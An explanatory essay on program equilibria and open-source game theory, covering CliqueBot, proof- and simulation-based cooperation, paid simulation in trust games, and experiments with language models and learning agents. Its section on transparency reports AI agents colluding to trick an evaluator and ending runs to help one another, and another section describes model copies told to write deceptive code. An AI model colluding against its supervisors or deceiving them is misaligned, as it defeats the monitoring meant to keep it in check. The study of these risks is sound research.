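Take a prisoner's dilemma played once, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players submit this program:

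1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. If they differ in any way, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $2. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects and get at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they will never meet again and no court enforces their agreement. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

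The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. According to *Program equilibrium*, a researcher named Howard wrote a short program in 1988 that printed "Same Program" when given an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Tennenholtz's programs had access to both players' code, so they didn't need any trick to recognise themselves, as *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* explains.

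Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any average payoffs that are possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. In this dilemma, each can guarantee $1 by defecting. Suppose the players agree on a pair of programs. If both texts are as agreed, the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time and the second player's always cooperates, so the players average $2.40 and $1.20. The second player has no reason to submit a different program, because the first player's program would then defect and she would get $1 at most. But if each player submits a program designed to get the larger share, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets $1.

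Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that CliqueBot requires full access to the other program's code and very careful coordination on the exact program. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs defect against each other even if they would otherwise behave identically.

A player who follows CDT can reach the cooperative outcome, because she makes her choice before the programs run. Submitting a program is a commitment that the other program reads before it acts, so it helps cause the other program's act, as the leader's move does in Bagwell's game. If she expects the other player to submit CliqueBot, CDT recommends that she submit it too. She couldn't do better by submitting a program that applied CDT to its own choice when it ran. That program would defect because the other had already read it, but its text would differ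 from CliqueBot's, so the other program would defect as well.

### Cooperation by proof

A less brittle program would respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2014 called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

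When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on a proof about the other's, which depends on a proof about the first's, and so on without end. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate anyway. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

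1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate, and P is true.
2. The formal system can go through step 1 itself, because the step follows from the two programs' code. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

A real program must eventually stop searching for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Earlier researchers had shown that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. As long as the formal system proves only truths, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The most an opponent can get from it is therefore the $2 for mutual cooperation, so a pair of DupocBots is also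 a program equilibrium.

It can be hard to work out what such programs will do. For example, the outcome when DupocBot meets a counterpart called CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues resolved it. They also wrote their results in a form that the proof-checking software Lean can verify, though some outcomes still depend on unanswered questions about how long certain proofs must be.

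Proofs are even less practical when the programs are not designed for them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's source code. The attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored the other's code and played at random.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does, and then do the same. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple remedy, which makes the program work like this:

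1. With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one.
3. Do whatever the other program did in the simulation.

When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end. If ε is 5%, it has 20 levels on average. The program at the deepest level cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on up to the real programs, which both cooperate. The programs can have different text and even different values of ε.

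To see when this is stable, suppose one player instead submits a program that cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the first player's expected payoff in dollars is

1 + 2 × [ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x

If ε is below one half, this rises with x to a maximum of $2 at x = 1, so nobody gains by submitting a less cooperative program. The readability condition, B × (p − q) > c, gives the same limit, since B is $2, c is $1, a cooperator always meets cooperation, and a defector meets it only with probability ε. The remedy also costs little. At ε = 5%, a program that always defects averages $1.10 against Oesterheld's program, which averages $0.95.

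*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* constructs programs that reach a much wider range of outcomes than Oesterheld's. But it also proves that, unless the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs reach by comparing texts.

Kovarik and colleagues study a version in which the two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter together before they act. With a single simulation, both defect, because once they have watched it they know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other. The researchers therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device won't run another. An agent now can't tell whether it is real. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, in which case they defect. An agent that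 has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, and defecting would then gain it $1. In the other 99% of cases, its defection would lead the real agents to defect, and its real counterpart would lose $1. Defecting therefore has an expected loss of 98 cents.

This is the simulation argument for CDT applied to two players and a fully specified device. It also requires the simulated agents to care only about what the real ones get. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to repeating the original game with no fixed end. Like repeated play, it allows extortion. For example, one agent could threaten to stop cooperating unless the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations was divisible by ten.

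### Paying to look

The programs described so far read each other for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In one example, Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble invest her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, the system takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice doesn't invest, because Bobble would make more by defecting if she trusted the system.

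Bobble now shares some of the code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do. The system can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't react to being in one. After running the simulation, Alice trusts Bobble only if the system cooperated in it. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | System cooperates | System defects |
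|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without looking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would pay $7,000 each time to learn what she already knew. But if she never simulated, Bobble would defect. So in the cooperative equilibrium both randomise, each with the probabilities that make the other indifferent between their options.

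Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting without looking and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating. These are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts without looking. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and expects 150t by defecting. These are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice simulates 5/6 of the time. On average Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000, whereas both would otherwise have made nothing.

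Bobble gains by being open to inspection, and the readability condition shows how much inspection this takes. A company that defects gains $150,000 from being trusted, and cooperating means giving up $125,000 of that. Alice is certain to trust a cooperative Bobble and trusts a defecting one 1/6 of the time. The difference, 5/6, equals $125,000 divided by $150,000. As in Bagwell's game, a forecaster with her own interests checks just often enough to make cooperating and defecting equally profitable.

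Changing the cost of simulation changes Bobble's behaviour but not Alice's. She simulates 5/6 of the time because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice averages | Bobble averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 83% | 2% | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Once the cost reaches $20,000, Alice gains nothing from the arrangement. Even at lower costs, simulation doesn't guarantee trust. At any positive cost there is also an equilibrium in which she walks out without looking because she expects Bobble to defect. At a cost of $7,000, she does this if she thinks the chance of defection is at least 72%. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium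 that is better for both, barring certain ties in the payoffs.

They observe that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are versions of this trust game in which the predictor always simulates and always responds to what it finds. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker always reads the hitchhiker's face. If doing so took effort, she would sometimes skip it, and some hitchhikers would get home without intending to pay.

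### When simulation backfires

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, being able to simulate the other player can only help the simulator. In other games it can hurt her, even when simulating is free and optional. Kovařík and colleagues show this with the game below, where the simulator's payoff comes first.

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
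|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses left, which is better for him in both rows. The simulator therefore chooses down and gets 2. But if he expects her to simulate him, he chooses right. Her best reply is then up, which gives him 2 instead of 1 and her 1 instead of 2. Her ability to simulate him makes him the leader. When simulation is free, the first equilibrium remains possible, but if someone pays her to simulate, only the second, which is worse for her, is left.

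Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose a woman invites a man to join a start-up that will earn each of them 100. He will put his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If she could easily simulate him, she would learn the password and take the money. He foresees this and declines, so both lose a profitable venture. He wants her to be able to predict whether he will work with her, but not his password.

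### A partner who can toss a coin in private

In the trust game, Alice learns exactly what the system will do. If the system could generate random numbers she can't predict, she would learn only the probability of each action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) find in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that such randomisation can destroy the benefit of simulation.

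In their version, Alice may lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If the robot cooperates, each makes $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and she loses it. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000 and reveals the probability r that it will cooperate. In thousands of dollars, trusting it is worth

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100

This is positive whenever r is above 5/6, so Alice would trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, or 90%, and Bob has no reason to submit one that always cooperates. At 5/6, his average profit when she trusts him is about $33,300, compared with $20,000 for a robot that always cooperates. By the time Alice knows r, she has already paid for the simulation and can't get the money back, so she accepts even a robot that leaves her almost nothing. Since she can foresee this, she has no reason to pay for the simulation, and in the only equilibrium she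 walks out.

Bob would be better off if he couldn't randomise. An agent that commits to probabilities can keep more of the gains for itself, as the leader in Bagwell's game did, but Bob keeps so much that his partner stops simulating him. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never makes both players better off in games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying, provided that the simulated player never picks a reply when another would be better for both.

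Alice can restore the benefit if she can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can use a safer arrangement in which each makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. She now prefers full trust only if r is at least about 88%, and Bob makes less if she chooses partial trust. He therefore lowers r no further than that, which leaves her an average profit of about $5,900 before the cost of simulating.

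In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88% robot, but 8% of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust. On average, she gets about $3,400 and he gets about $17,200. Unpredictable randomness can also help both players when privacy matters. If the second partner in the start-up picks his password at random, a simulation can reveal that he will join but not what his password is.

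### Transparency that helps the wrong parties

Duclaux and colleagues also consider cases where mutual cooperation harms someone else. Some methods of supervising AI systems rely on one system to criticise or report another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion against their supervisors. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

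A supervisor might therefore want to limit what such systems can learn about each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. With full transparency, the belief identifies the other program exactly. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, so the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

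Between these extremes, a program might learn only which company made its opponent. If it cooperates with every program from that company, the other player can submit a defecting program from the same company, and the first program will still cooperate. More detailed information about the opponent makes this kind of exploitation harder. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. These experiments used programs in a formal model, so they don't show how much deployed AI systems would collude.

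### Language models as players

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now watch them play such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models understood programs. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperated.

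The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings, so that the model had to follow the logic, it was still right 84.2% of the time. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify. The scores are for models available in 2025 answering one simple question about short programs. They suggest that a language model can usefully judge a program without a proof about it, though it can be wrong.

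The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, both copies wrote a program, and the programs played a base game of ten moves. After each round, each copy could read the other's program before writing its next one. The base game was either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The researchers repeated each match ten times and gave the copies one of three instructions: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped.

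The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. The copies told to avoid deception relied mainly on defences and on imitating the other program. Since each copy knew that the other would read its code before the next round, it had ordinary causal reasons to write code that invited cooperation. The experiment shows that models can use readable code strategically, but it doesn't test whether they would keep a commitment when nobody could respond later.

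Glass had players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and can read the other's strategy before deciding. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 applied each strategy to each opponent. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those who would share with it, and eight of the nine, including its own copy, shared with it. Only five shared with the strategy that always shared. The strategy that never shared came last, receiving a share only from the one that always shared. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so being readably cooperative was worthwhile even if it raised the chance of receiving a share by only 20 percentage points. But seven of the nine strategies Glass entered were conditional, which favoured players who met their conditions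 for sharing.

### Language models told how alike they are

Two copies of the same model are in much the same position as the twins in MacDermott and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how a model plays when told only how similar its opponent is. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each score. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected nearly every time.

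| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

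The six models that went from never to always cooperating reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoff and hardly ever to the welfare of both players. The argument that similar players would choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow CDT, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't influence, and it defected even at a score of 100%.

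Under EDT, the score at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what the score means. Suppose the payoffs are again $2, $0, $3 and $1, and the score is X. If X is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 3 − 2X, so EDT recommends cooperating when X is above 75%. If X is instead the chance that the other player's choice follows the model's, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth $1, so the threshold is 50%. Kundu and colleagues found that models used the second assumption more often, though a few assumed that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. Under CDT, the score doesn't affect which choice a model should make.

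Other results suggest that some models weren't calculating anything so definite. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. Cooperating because of a meaningless number is a mistake under both EDT and CDT.

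More capable models seem to lean towards EDT. Oesterheld and others found this with a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems that they released in 2024, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation could reflect what the models have read and how their developers trained them, as well as how well they reason, so it doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. Most of the human decision theorists surveyed in 2020 favoured taking two boxes, contrary to EDT.

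Higher winnings would not settle the matter either. If models that cooperate with their copies earn more than models that defect against theirs, a causal theorist can give the same reply that Gibbard and Harper gave to one-boxers. Experiments can measure how often models cooperate and how much they earn, but both sides already agreed about who would earn more.

### Learning agents in front of the boxes

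Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, gave a small artificial agent Newcomb's problem itself. Reinforcement learning is a way of training agents through rewards. The agent in this paper can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent could take one box with any probability p, and the predictor forecast one-boxing with probability

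p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)

where R is its accuracy. The agent's expected payoff is ten times this, plus 1 − p for the dollar it takes when it chooses both boxes. This increases with p when R is above 0.55, the figure Neal gave for a prize ten times the sure sum. Over 1,000 simulated rounds, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, as the calculation recommends.

The researchers had told the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depended on its policy, so, as they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn in this problem. Because it had only one hypothesis, its caution about worst cases made no difference either. The result shows that an agent programmed to compare policies will choose the best one, but it gives no independent reason to compare policies instead of acts.

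An agent that has to learn from its rewards may do worse. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about agents that learn a value for each act and prefer acts with higher values. In Newcomb-like problems, such agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, which still look best once the agent is following them but may not earn the most.

This happens because, in the formula above, the forecast depends on p but not on which act the agent happens to draw in a given round. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent starts by taking one box half the time. The opaque box is then full half the time whichever act comes up, so the agent averages $5 in the rounds when it takes one box and $6 in the rounds when it takes both. It learns to take both boxes more often. As it does, the box is full less often, but at every stage taking both still earns $1 more on average, and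 its rewards correctly reflect this. The agent ends up taking both boxes every time and getting $1 a round, although it could have had $10 by always taking one.
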